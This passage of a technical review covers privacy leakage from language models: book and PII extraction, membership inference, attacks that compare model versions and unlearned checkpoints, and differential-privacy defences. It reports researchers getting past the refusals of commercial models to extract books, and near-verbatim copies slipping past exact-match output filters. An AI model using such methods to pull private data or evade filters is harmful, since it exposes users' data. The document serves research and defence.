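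The later results on production models concern books. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025 with text-only access. They supplied the opening words of a book, then repeatedly asked the model to continue. They recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Each figure comes from one run with settings chosen for that model, so the figures can't be used to rank the models. Most attempts on the eleven copyrighted books in the study yielded 10% or less. The results also may not apply to user data, because famous books circulate in many copies and quotations, while a support chat may occur only once.

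Barbero and colleagues trained another model on the data they extracted from open models, and it recovered a meaningful part of the original's performance. A company could therefore lose valuable know-how through such extraction, as well as personal details. The attack requires control over the hidden formatting around a conversation, which closed products don't normally allow, so it does not carry over to them directly.

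### How many attempts extraction takes

Reports on new models often give an extraction rate. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) describes the usual test. The tester splits a training text in two, gives the model the first part, and always takes the most probable next token (greedy decoding). The text counts as extractable if the model reproduces the second part exactly. Greedy decoding gives the same output every time, so the tester prompts the model only once.

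Most products instead pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, and users can ask again. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore start from the probability q that one sample reproduces the second part. Because q is the product of the token probabilities, a tester who can read these needs only one pass through the model to calculate it. One sample misses with probability 1 − q and n independent samples all miss with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so

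chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each sample has probability q = 0.001 of revealing the data, a single query will almost certainly reveal nothing. The chance of at least one success in n independent samples is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which reaches 50% at about 693 samples and 90% at about 2,300.

A greedy test can miss a string that leaks often. Suppose the second part has 50 tokens, and the model gives 49 of them a probability of 0.99 each. At the remaining position, it gives the correct token 0.4 and a wrong token 0.6. Greedy decoding takes the wrong token every time, so the tester records no leak. Random sampling reproduces the whole passage with a probability of 0.4 × 0.99⁴⁹, or about one time in four. Hayes and colleagues found a real passage of this kind, which Pythia 12B never produced under greedy decoding but produced in 16.2% of samples.

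Testing with greedy decoding can also overstate how often users would see a memorized passage. If each of the 50 tokens in a passage has a probability of 0.87, greedy decoding reproduces the passage, but a user who samples sees it about once in a thousand attempts.

The greedy test extracted 1.3% of 10,000 Enron emails from Pythia 2.8B's training data, while repeated sampling could extract up to 9.04%. For the larger Pythia 12B, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. Lucky guesses probably explain few of these matches, because when Hayes and colleagues ran the same test on emails the 2.8B model had never seen, fewer than 1% matched even after very many samples. With only a few samples, however, the greedy rate overstated how much could be extracted. Sampling needed more than 17 tries per text to match the greedy rate when a text counted as extractable only if the chance of success was at least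 one half.

The choice of test can also change which model appears to leak more. Pythia 1B leaked more than GPT-Neo 1.3B under the greedy test, but less when both models were sampled the same number of times. A company that used greedy tests to choose between two checkpoints could release the leakier one.

The n samples can come from ordinary users. If a thousand users a day open a file with the same unusual header, and the header draws out a memorized string with probability q = 0.001, the string will appear about once a day. Liu and colleagues propose requiring that any attacker need at least 2ᵇ queries on average to extract any protected run of a given length, which is about a million queries at b = 20.

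### Membership inference with a reference model

Sometimes an attacker already has a text and only wants to know whether the model trained on it. The answer alone can reveal sensitive information. *Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on records of patients who all have the same disease, where a record's presence in the training data reveals the patient's diagnosis. With a coding agent, an attacker might want to know whether a leaked source file had passed through the service.

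A text that the model predicts well may simply be easy, so the attacker compares the model with a second one, the reference model, much as *TRAP* does. For each token, the attacker calculates

log(probability under the fine-tuned model) − log(probability under the reference model)

A stock phrase is probable under both the fine-tuned model and the reference model, so the difference is close to zero. If an odd surname rises from 0.01 to 0.05, something in the fine-tuning made it five times as likely. The best reference is usually the model as it was just before fine-tuning. *JUMP* (Jun and No, 2026) tested this on two diffusion language models, which fill in several missing tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. The attack reached AUCs of 0.902 and 0.942 with the earlier checkpoint, but only 0.609 and 0.638 without it. In a product with frequent updates, the previous checkpoint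 can serve as the reference.

An attack is useful only if it raises few false alarms, so researchers report the true-positive rate (the share of training texts it identifies) at a fixed false-positive rate (the share of other texts it wrongly flags). *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) presents an attack called EZ-MIA, which looks only at tokens that the fine-tuned model fails to predict. Fine-tuning tends to raise the probability of the correct token even in these cases if the text was in the training data. The attack divides the total increase in probability by the total decrease. On GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, it identified 66.3% of training texts at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 17.5% for the best earlier attack. At a rate of 0.1%, it identified 14.0%, compared with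 1.8%.

Suppose someone tests 10,000 files, of which 100 were in the training data. At a false positive rate of 1%, EZ-MIA would correctly flag 66 files and wrongly flag 99. At 0.1%, it would correctly flag 14 and wrongly flag about 10. Even a strong attack of this kind is weak evidence about any single file when few of the candidates were in the training data.

Averaging over a whole text also weakens the signal, as Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*. When they compared a fine-tuned model with its base over 10 million tokens, the largest improvements came on specialist terms used throughout the field. These terms appeared in both training texts and other texts, and they dominated the averages. Their attack slides short windows along the text and counts how many indicate that it was in the training data,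 so one extreme token can't determine the result. Averaged over eleven datasets, it identified 14.6% of training texts at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 5.2% for the best competing method.

Training a LoRA adapter leaks less of the training data than training all the weights, but it still leaks some. Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on news articles both ways. At a 1% false-positive rate, the EZ-MIA attack identified 99.0% of the training texts when all the weights had been trained, and 17.6% when only an adapter had. For the much smaller GPT-2, the figures were 82.6% and 1.5%. On a different news dataset, however, the attack identified 46.7% of the texts used to train a Llama-2-7B adapter.

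*LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) tested attackers with access to the base model and an adapter's full weights, and deliberately avoided excessive training. The attacks identified training examples with an AUC of 0.775 on medical exam questions and 0.721 on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations contributed by volunteers. These results show that an adapter can reveal which conversations it was trained on, though an AUC doesn't measure how many an attack can identify with few false alarms. Randomly switching off parts of the adapter during training (dropout) and leaving certain layers out of the adaptation each reduced the risk without much loss of quality.

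The attacks by Ilić, Chen and Ran and their colleagues all need token probabilities for a text the attacker supplies, and they work best when the attacker also has the base model. An employee with access to the checkpoints can therefore run them, but a customer who receives only text cannot. These tests also fine-tuned models on small datasets for several passes, which strengthens the signal the attacks detect.

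### Records that averages hide

An average can look harmless even when a few people are fully exposed. Suppose 10 of 1,000 training records leak completely and the other 990 leave no detectable trace. The 10 always rank above records outside the training set, and the 990 do so half the time. The AUC is therefore 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505, which an auditor would read as almost pure chance (0.5).

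Maricato first tested whether sampled text could reveal membership in the training data of the Pythia models. On a carefully matched set of documents, a simple classifier that used only the documents' words, without querying any model, reached an AUC of 0.646. Adding the model's samples raised the AUC by just 0.009, which was within the margin of error, so this test detected no leakage from the samples.

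He then took 500 training documents that contained a real email address or phone number. He prompted Pythia-6.9B with the text just before it and drew 32 samples. To exclude addresses and numbers that the model outputs regardless of the prompt, he repeated the query with text from an unrelated document. In 83 cases (16.6%), the model produced the exact address or number after the original text but not after the unrelated text. For email addresses alone, the rate was 21.3%.

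The rate was 35.8% when the preceding text was code, markup or configuration, and 12.1% when it was prose. One possible reason is that code files often share a header with the maintainer's address, and the unrelated-text check would not exclude an address repeated across one project. Coding agents' sessions also often contain that kind of repetition. Sixteen tokens of preceding text were enough, and many file headers are longer than that.

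Membership scores measure how much training changed the probability of a text, while extraction depends on how high that probability ends up. Training might make a secret a million times as likely, from one in a trillion to one in a million. That change is easy to detect, but extracting the secret would still take about a million samples. A famous passage that the base model had already memorized may be extracted immediately, even though the latest training hardly changed its probability. Liu and colleagues prove that a low risk of either membership inference or extraction does not guarantee a low risk of the other. The two risks can also differ in diffusion language models. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* that these models leak substantially less personal information than ordinary language models in matched tests, but Jun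 and No could infer membership from fine-tuned ones with high accuracy.

### From web text to user conversations

Most of this evidence comes from web pages, books or small models fine-tuned by researchers. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) argues that research on language models and privacy focuses too much on memorization, often of text that was already public. Of the 1,322 privacy papers it reviews, 92% deal with training-data leakage or with protecting chats from direct exposure. Meanwhile, more than 370,000 Grok conversations were exposed through public links, without anyone having to extract them from the weights. For most users today, a breach at the provider is a simpler way for a whole conversation to leak than extraction from the model.

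Chats enter training, sometimes even after users have opted out. Mireshghallah and Li found that giving a thumbs up or down allowed OpenAI to train on the whole conversation, even if the user had opted out.

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) reports the experiment closest to this situation. It considers a company that fine-tunes a model on examples contributed by users, as the makers of the chatbot Vicuna did with conversations shared online. The attacker knows only the general subject of the examples and receives only text from the model. Furukawa and Oprea fine-tuned four open models for three passes on about 5,000 maths or coding questions with answers. The attacker then requested questions on about 400 topics, with an average of 100 samples per topic. Qwen2.5-14B reproduced 2.38% of its fine-tuning questions nearly word for word, and Llama-3.1-8B,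 fine-tuned on another dataset, reproduced 1.90%. Both rates rose when the attacker had also planted examples in the training data.

At these rates, roughly 100 contributions came out of a model whose users had seen only text. However, the questions came from public training sets, not private messages. Maths questions also follow standard wording, so a model might produce some near matches without having stored the originals. In the main tests, the model trained on both the questions and the answers, which makes the questions easier to extract than training on the answers alone.

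None of these experiments recovered a private chat from a commercial model that had trained on it. Outside researchers would find such a test hard to run because they can't see the company's training data and couldn't recognize most private text if it appeared. The lack of a public case is therefore only weak evidence of safety. It is also unclear how well the measured rates would apply to a commercial model. Learning from rewards and mixing many people's sessions should lower them, while larger models and names repeated across hundreds of sessions should raise them. The company could resolve much of this uncertainty by measuring q for details from real sessions before it deletes the logs.

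### Refusals and output filters

Training a model to refuse requests for memorized text makes extraction harder but leaves the text in the weights. Under the attack by Nasr and colleagues, the model behind ChatGPT output training data three times as often as the base model without that training. In the book experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused until Ahmed and colleagues got around their safeguards with a simple published method. GPT-4.1 took about 20 times as many attempts and refused again after the first chapter. The researchers told the four companies about the procedure on 9 September 2025, and three months later it still worked on some of the systems. Refusal training also does little to stop a model from inserting a memorized server address into ordinary code when nobody has asked for private data.

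An output filter checks the finished answer, so it can catch this kind of leak too. A basic filter blocks only exact matches to protected text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) shows that small changes get past this filter. With the open model OLMo 2 32B, 1.42% of the Wikipedia passages tested were extractable word for word, and 2.57% were extractable if a few tokens could differ. Some passages had zero chance of being copied exactly but an over 85% chance of being copied with small differences. A filter that also blocks near matches would catch more of these copies, but it would block more harmless text.

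Phone numbers and access keys suit exact matching better, since one wrong character makes them useless. A filter can also recognize many keys by their format, without a list. Project names and internal code have no such format, so the company would need a list of what to protect, which would also be a store of user data. The filter must also let an agent repeat a user's own address from the open file, but block the same address when the model memorized it from another user's session.

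Limiting queries helps against an attacker with a single account. If each attempt succeeds with probability q = 0.001, 20 attempts give only a 2% chance of success, although an attacker with many accounts can make many more. Withholding token probabilities prevents direct scoring of guesses, but Maricato needed only sampled text to recover the 83 addresses and numbers. These defences work only when the company runs the model, because someone with a copy of the checkpoint can leave out the filter and sample without limit.

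## What comparing successive versions of a model reveals

An attacker with one checkpoint has to separate what recent users contributed from everything the model learned earlier. Two successive versions make this easier, because whatever both versions know cancels out. Jagielski, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models*, explain the effect with averages. Suppose a company publishes the average salary of its 100 employees, $50,000, and a month later the average for 101 employees, $50,500. Neither figure reveals anyone's pay, but together they give the newcomer's salary:

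101 × 50,500 − 100 × 50,000 = $100,500

Nobody can subtract one language model from another this exactly, but the differences between two successive versions depend heavily on the data in the update. A company that updates its model several times a day produces many pairs of versions to compare.

### The differential score

Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, developed an attack of this kind for language models. Their attacker can send any text to both the old model M and the new model M′, and sees the probability each gives to every possible next token. The attacker knows nothing about the training data and wants to recover text that only the update contained. For a phrase of n tokens, the differential score is

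DS = sum over all tokens of [M′(token | preceding tokens) − M(token | preceding tokens)]

Each token can add at most 1, so a five-token phrase can score at most 5. A relative version divides each increase by the old probability, which gives more weight to tokens that used to be very unlikely.

Suppose a company updates its model on messages about a secret project called Heron. The attacker supplies the word "project" and compares two continuations, with these made-up probabilities for their first and second words:

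| Continuation | Old model | New model | Differential score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "manager said" | 0.20, 0.30 | 0.20, 0.31 | 0.01 |
| "Heron delayed" | 0.0001, 0.01 | 0.02, 0.41 | 0.42 |

Someone who samples only from the new model sees "manager said" over seven times as often as "Heron delayed". The differential score instead ranks the secret, "Heron delayed", far higher. The gap is even wider on the relative score, which is about 239 for "Heron delayed" and 0.03 for "manager said".

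The differential rank of a phrase is the number of phrases of the same length with a higher differential score, so the most exposed phrase has rank 0. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, there are 10²⁰ possible five-token phrases, too many to score, so Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues used beam search. It keeps the highest-scoring single tokens, extends each with every token in the vocabulary, keeps the best results and repeats. The search can miss a phrase that begins with common words, because the probabilities of those words barely change between model versions.

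### What the comparison recovered

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues trained small models on three text collections of 0.9 million, 20 million and 103 million tokens. They then trained new versions on the same text plus repeated copies of a five-word canary, such as "NASA used deadly carbon devices". In most of these tests, comparing the two versions ranked the canary first without any prompt. Canaries with rare words were easier to recover. With five copies among the 20 million tokens, a canary of only rare words scored 2.83, while the NASA phrase, which mixes rare and common words, scored 0.23.

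They also added real messages from online newsgroups to a model trained on Reddit comments. After an update with messages about ice hockey, the top results included "National Hockey League champions" and "Minnesota North Stars playoff". After an update with messages about Middle Eastern politics, they prompted the search with the word "Turkey", and the second result was "Turkey searched an American plane". This sentence appeared six times in the messages and never in the Reddit data. The same search on the new model alone did not return it in the first 10,000 results.

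However, some high-scoring phrases never appeared in the messages. For example, "Saudi troops surrounded village" scored highly, but the closest real text was "our troops surrounded village". An attacker can therefore learn what an update was about more reliably than what any particular person wrote.

Adding other data to the update gave little protection. When Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues retrained the model from scratch, a canary's score stayed at about 3.04 even when the update included as much harmless new text as the original training data, because training on unrelated text doesn't specifically make the canary less likely. With the same amount of extra text, the score was higher, at 3.27, when they continued training from the old weights, as frequent updates normally do. But it fell to 0.26 after a further round of training on other data. An attacker who misses the version released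 just after the canary's update therefore loses most of the signal.

### Batch size and the number of updates

Jagielski and colleagues studied an easier task for the attacker, membership inference, which here means working out whether a given record was in an update. Their attack computes a membership score for the record under each version of the model and takes the difference or ratio of the two scores. On a model that classifies pictures of clothing, an attacker with only the new version was right about 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With both versions, accuracy rose to 79% for an update of 10 pictures and 70% for one of 320. Larger updates leaked less, but even an update about a third the size of the original training set still leaked. For a text model updated on ten film reviews, having both versions raised accuracy from 50% to 63%.

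These are the best of several attacks, and they assume the attacker can set the decision threshold using a batch of records from inside and outside the update. A more realistic attacker, who trains a substitute model to find the threshold, did about as well in most tests.

A series of updates can also reveal when someone's data entered the model. For a medical model, this might show when a patient fell ill. Jagielski and colleagues tested whether an attacker could tell both that a picture was in the training data and which update had added it. With two updates, the attack succeeded 50.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With eight, it succeeded 38.1% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. More updates make the right one harder to identify but increase the attacker's advantage over guessing, from about twofold to sixfold.

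Data unfamiliar to the old model can leak more than familiar data. When an update introduced kinds of pictures that the old model handled badly, accuracy rose from 56% to 69% as the change became more abrupt. The first users from a new industry or language group may therefore be more exposed than users whose work resembles everyone else's.

### Updates by reinforcement learning

Comparing the probability of a fixed text reveals less about what a model was trained on when the training was reinforcement learning, which rewards answers the model wrote itself. In *From Representation to Readout* (2026), two passes of supervised fine-tuning raised the AUC of a simple probability-based test from 0.491 to 0.908, while reinforcement learning raised it far less. But reinforcement learning still affected the model's accuracy, which rose from 14.1% to 17.0% on the training problems and fell from 13.2%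 to 8.8% on similar problems outside the training set, though the margin of error was wide.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, used such traces in an attack that identifies which problems a model was trained on. They sampled several answers to a maths problem from the versions before and after training, then compared how often each version was right and measured how far the token probabilities had shifted. The attack's AUC was between 0.71 and 0.84, while none of the probability-based methods they tried exceeded 0.65. Problems that the model solved every time before training were almost impossible to identify, since there was nothing left to learn from them.

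This attack can reveal that a task was in the training data, but only if the attacker already has the task and can check answers automatically. An outsider can't check them when the reward comes from users' reactions, as in Cursor's loop. Liu and colleagues also trained for up to 60 passes over the same problems, and early in training their attack did little better than chance. A live service that uses each session once or twice should leave a weaker trace.

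### How deleting a record can expose it

Suppose the employee who earns $100,500 asks the company to remove their salary, and the company publishes a new average for the remaining 100 employees. Anyone who kept the old average can now calculate the deleted salary. Similarly, *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (2024) shows that an attacker who has a linear regression model's parameters from before and after a deletion can accurately reconstruct the deleted record.

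Deleting a record from a model's training data can expose that record to someone who compares the model before and after. In *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on 5,000 records each, then removed one record and retrained from scratch. Their attacker saw the probabilities that both versions gave for a record and had to decide whether it was the deleted one. For a decision tree trained on census data, this attack had an AUC of 0.882, while ordinary membership inference on the old model alone had an AUC of 0.497, no better than chance.

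The leak varied greatly between models. A small neural network that recognized handwritten digits gave an AUC of only 0.511, while a larger, heavily overfitted image classifier reached 0.881. Deleting several records together reduced the leak. For one model trained on location data, the AUC fell from 0.972 for a single deletion to 0.842 when ten of the 5,000 records were deleted at once.

Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, went further and recovered deleted text from language models. They fine-tuned a model on a dataset, then started again from the same base model and fine-tuned it without a tenth of the data. This is exact unlearning. The attacker knows the beginning of a deleted passage and generates the rest by giving each possible next token the weight

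p(after) × [p(before) / p(after)]ʷ

where p(before) and p(after) are its probabilities under the models before and after the deletion, and w is greater than 1. At w = 1, this is simply the old model. A larger w exaggerates whatever the deletion changed.

Suppose a patient's surname has a probability of 0.1 before the deletion and 0.01 after it, while a common word goes from 0.4 to 0.5. Using the old model alone, the attacker would choose the common word. With w = 2, the surname gets a weight of 0.01 × 10² = 1 and the common word 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.32, so the attacker chooses the surname. A filter removes tokens that had extremely low probability under the old model, because tiny probabilities could otherwise produce nonsense.

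Wu and colleagues tested the small model Phi-1.5 before and after sentences from BBC news articles were deleted from it. Given the first half of a deleted sentence, the old version reproduced the second half word for word in 10.1% of cases, and the new version did so in 0.4%. Using both versions, the researchers recovered 22.4% of the second halves. The comparison added less for Llama-2-7B, where the rate rose from 38.4% with the old version alone to 43.8% with both. On made-up medical records, where the attacker knew details such as a patient's name and date of birth, the rate rose from 14% to 21%.

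Most of what the attacker recovered from Llama was therefore already available from the old version. Some of the gain may not depend on the deletion, since an attacker could also compare the old version with the public base model. But an attacker can use the deletion to work out where to look. The size of the deleted set made little difference in these tests. Training the cleaned model on unrelated text ten times the size of the deleted set reduced the extraction rate only slightly.

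### Who can make the comparison

These attacks are hardest for an ordinary customer of a hosted product, who has only their saved answers from the old version once the provider retires it. The beam search needs both versions to be available because it chooses each query based on earlier answers from both. An attacker with saved answers can only repeat questions they asked before the update. This lets them test a suspected secret, but not search freely for unknown ones.

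Hiding token probabilities makes the comparison even harder. Chen and colleagues found that showing only the top answer's probability barely weakened their attack, while showing the answer without any probability reduced it to roughly chance. Jagielski and colleagues proved, under fairly mild assumptions, that an attacker who sees only whether a classifier is right or wrong gains no accuracy from access to the old version.

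An attacker can estimate a language model's probabilities by asking it the same question many times. But if an update raises the chance of a phrase from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, detecting the change takes about 12,000 samples from each version, and the attacker has to collect the first set before the update. The provider may also have changed the model's instructions or output filter between the two sets, which would alter the answers.

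Merging many users' data in each update weakens tests for whether a typical record was included, as the results for larger batches and group deletions show. It does much less to protect a rare phrase that one team repeats in many sessions, because little in other users' data would counteract what the model learned from it.

By contrast, when a company fine-tunes a public model and gives customers the weights, they can compare them with the original, which anyone can download. Anyone who holds a LoRA adapter and its base model also has both versions. Using the public model as the earlier version, Ilić and colleagues identified 54.1% of the training texts at a false-positive rate of 1% after one pass of full fine-tuning, and 90.2% after three. For a code model with a LoRA adapter, they identified 38.8%.

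Someone with both sets of weights can learn about the fine-tuning data without a candidate text to test. *Diff Mining* (2026) runs both models on ordinary text and lists the tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares the models' internal signals on the first few tokens of unrelated text. Amplifying the difference and adding it to the fine-tuned model's signals makes the model write text that resembles the fine-tuning data. These methods mainly reveal the subject of the training, but the subject alone could be a trade secret.

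Adapters for a single company need particular care if updates are frequent. Each batch of training data then comes from only a few employees, and a coworker with access to successive versions may know enough about their work to guess what to test for.

The provider's own staff can also compare versions if the company archives its checkpoints. Companies have good reason to do so, because they may need to restore an old checkpoint after a bad update. But if a company honours a deletion request and keeps the earlier checkpoint, its servers hold both versions the attack needs. Destroying the earlier checkpoint removes that risk, but the company can then no longer restore it. It also doesn't affect copies that customers have already downloaded.

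## Limiting what each user can leave in the weights with differential privacy

Differential privacy (DP) limits how much one person's data can change the weights during training, whereas filters and refusals act on a finished model. The limit holds for any attack on those weights, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. However, DP makes the model less accurate, and the guarantee weakens each time the same person's data enter another update.

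### The definition

DP compares two versions of a training run, one with a person's data and one without. Training involves chance, so each version can end in many different sets of weights. Call the training method A, the two datasets D and D′, and any set of possible outcomes S. In the form given by Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

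Pr[A(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) in S] + δ

for every such pair of datasets, in either order, and for every S. No outcome may be more than e^ε times as likely with the person's data as without them, apart from a small allowance δ. One possible S is the set of all weights that make the model complete "the side door code is" with 4071.

Epsilon (ε) limits what an attacker can learn. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a colleague's sessions were in the training data. If δ is zero, studying the weights can raise that estimate to at most 52.5% when ε is 0.1, 73% when ε is 1, and 99.97% when ε is 8.

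Delta (δ) allows for rare failures. A program that published one randomly chosen record out of a million would satisfy the definition with ε at zero and δ at one in a million, yet it would fully expose somebody every time. Developers therefore set δ well below one divided by the number of people in the data, as *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) does. That paper also lists the post-processing property of DP, which means that no later computation on the weights can weaken the guarantee unless it uses the data again. The guarantee therefore holds against someone who steals a checkpoint as well as someone who only chats with the model.

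### Training with clipped gradients and noise

The standard method is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. It changes the ordinary update as follows:

1. The training program draws a random batch, in which each example has the same small chance of taking part.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each example.
3. It clips each gradient. If the gradient's length (the square root of the sum of its squared values) exceeds a limit C, the program scales it down to C.
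4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise with standard deviation σC to the total for each weight, and divides by the batch size.
5. It updates the weights with the result and records how much privacy the step has cost. Training stops when the total reaches the planned ε.

After clipping, one example can move the sum by at most C, and the noise hides a change of that size. Clipping mainly affects unusual text. If C is 1, a routine message with a gradient of length 0.5 is unaffected, while a message full of unpredictable digits, with a gradient of length 8, loses seven eighths of its effect. The same cap limits how far one malicious user can push the model.

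The amount of noise doesn't depend on the number of examples in the batch, so in a large batch the noise is small relative to the sum of the gradients. But the program adds noise to every weight, so the total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of weights. *VaultGemma* (2025), Google's report on a privately trained model with a billion weights, gives a σ of 0.61 and a batch of about 518,000 text sequences. The noise in each step was therefore about 19,000 times as long as the limit C. The sum of the clipped gradients could be as long as 518,000 times C, but only if they all pointed the same way.

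Random batches also reduce the privacy loss from each step, because an observer cannot know which steps used a given example. Many experiments count this reduction without choosing batches at random. Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy*, calculated ε for random batches but, for speed, trained on shuffled data in fixed-size batches. They warn that shuffling can protect less than the calculated ε implies, and that nobody should report such figures for a model trained on sensitive data.

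### One message or one person

The developer decides whether D and D′ differ by one message, one conversation or everything a user has written. This choice, the unit of privacy, matters as much as ε. Most tests on language models protect a single example. If such a method has the guarantee (ε, δ), a user who contributed k examples has only

ε × k, with δ × (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

If ε is 0.1 for each example and a user contributes 100 examples, the user's ε is 10 and δ is about 209,000 times larger. If the developer keeps δ fixed, this general conversion from example-level to user-level privacy makes ε grow exponentially with the number of examples. Charles and colleagues derived an exact calculation for DP-SGD, in which ε grows roughly in proportion to the number of examples.

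Even proportional growth in ε leaves heavy users with little protection. In the Enron emails, Chua and colleagues counted a median of 2 messages per sender, but one sender had 5,049. An ε of 1 per message gives the typical sender a useful guarantee but gives the heaviest sender practically none. People who work with a coding agent every day are like that heavy sender, and they are also easier targets. *User Inference Attacks on LLMs* describes attacks that use a few samples of someone's writing to tell whether a model was trained on that person's data. The most vulnerable people were those who had contributed a lot and those whose data differed strongly from everyone else's.

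Developers can protect whole users in two ways. With example-level sampling, they keep at most a set number of examples from each user, run DP-SGD on individual examples, and add enough noise to protect all of a user's examples together. With user-level sampling, they sample users at random, average the gradients of each user's examples, and clip that average to norm C. Each user can then change the sum of the gradients by at most C, no matter how many examples they contributed.

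Charles and colleagues compared the two methods on a model with 350 million weights, using the same amount of computation for each. On questions and answers from 342,477 users of the programming site Stack Overflow, user-level sampling did at least as well as example-level sampling in every test. User-level sampling helps most when each person's examples are varied, because the gradients of those examples then partly cancel when averaged. For example-level sampling, the best cap was close to the median number of examples per user, so most of what the busiest users wrote went unused. Ganesh and Charles (2025) explain in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* that a higher cap keeps more data but requires more noise for everyone.

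User-level sampling is also harder to build, because the training system has to carry user IDs through the whole data pipeline and form batches by sampling users. At the end of 2025, none of the well-known libraries for private training offered it ready-made, according to *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025).

### Updates that never end

An ε for one training run bounds the privacy loss from that run alone. If a service retrains every day, an attacker may see every version, so the guarantee has to cover the whole sequence of released models. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) calls this setting continual release.

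If each person's data enter only one update, the privacy losses do not add up. Later updates start from weights that contain the person's protected contribution, but do not use that person's data again. A year of updates, each at ε = 0.1, then still gives each person a total ε of 0.1.

If the same person's data enter k updates, the simple rule is to add the epsilons. For 365 daily updates at 0.1 each, the total is 36.5. This assumes that every update reveals as much as it possibly can. In practice the losses vary at random and partly offset one another, and a result called advanced composition makes use of this. In exchange for an extra allowance δ′, it gives

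total ε = ε × √(2k × ln(1/δ′)) + k × ε × (e^ε − 1)

With δ′ at one in a million, the first term is 10.0 and the second is 3.8, so the total is about 13.9. The deltas of the 365 updates also add up.

| How often one user's data enter an update | Updates in a year | ε by simple addition | ε by advanced composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Monthly | 12 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Weekly | 52 | 5.2 | 4.3 |
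| Daily | 365 | 36.5 | 13.9 |
| Every five hours | 1,752 | 175.2 | 40.4 |

Both columns are valid upper limits, so a developer can use the lower one. The last row corresponds to Cursor's five-hour cycle and assumes a user who is active in every cycle, which is unlikely. Under both rules, the total keeps growing with more updates. At ε = 0.1 per day, ten years of daily updates bring the total under the advanced rule to about 70. The starting value of 0.1 is also optimistic, because applying it to all of a user's data in one update is stricter than any of the guarantees in the experiments and products described below.

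A company can therefore protect its regular users better by using their data less often. If a user's sessions enter one update a week instead of one a day, their ε after a year is 4.3 rather than 13.9, but the company gives up six sevenths of their data.

Streams cause another problem, which Chan, Shi and colleagues (2026) address in *Continual Learning With Participation Privacy*. Suppose the service starts an update after every 1,000 sessions. If one more person takes part, everyone after them shifts by one place, and every later batch changes slightly. The usual proofs don't cover this case because they assume that only one position in the stream differs. Chan and colleagues collect sessions in a buffer and release them in batches of random size, between U and 2U. Because the sizes are random, their proof needs to count changes in at most two neighbouring batches. U grows with (1/ε) ×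 ln(1/δ). For an ε of 0.1 and a δ of one in a million, this means batches on the order of 140 sessions, which a busy service would collect quickly.

They also prove conditions under which such guarantees hold when users react to each new model and so change the data for the next one. A deployed agent always has this feedback. But their main result bounds the privacy loss per participation, so someone who takes part k times still has k times the ε.

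### Noise that cancels out

DP-SGD depends on random batches, which are rarely possible when data arrives as a stream, because a company cannot draw today's batch from next month's users. DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularized-leader) chooses the noise differently, so it doesn't need random batches.

With a fixed learning rate, the weights after any number of steps are the starting weights minus the learning rate times the sum of all gradients so far. Accuracy therefore depends on the noise in that running sum. If each step adds independent noise with one unit of variance, the sum contains 1,023 units of noise variance after 1,023 steps.

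The tree version of DP-FTRL adds noise to the totals of blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more steps, up to 512. It can then build the sum of the first 1,023 steps from ten blocks. Each gradient is part of up to ten blocks, so every block needs ten times the noise variance for the same protection. The sum then contains 10 × 10 = 100 units of variance instead of 1,023, so the typical error is about a third as large. This calculation assumes each user takes part once.

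Part of the noise in each update cancels noise from earlier updates. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (Pillutla, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025) describes the tree as one member of a family of such methods, and later members choose the correlations more efficiently. *Correlated Noise Provably Beats Independent Noise for Differentially Private Learning* (Choquette-Choo, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2023) proves that correlated noise has an advantage over DP-SGD for some learning problems, including linear regression.

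### Gboard, a deployed case

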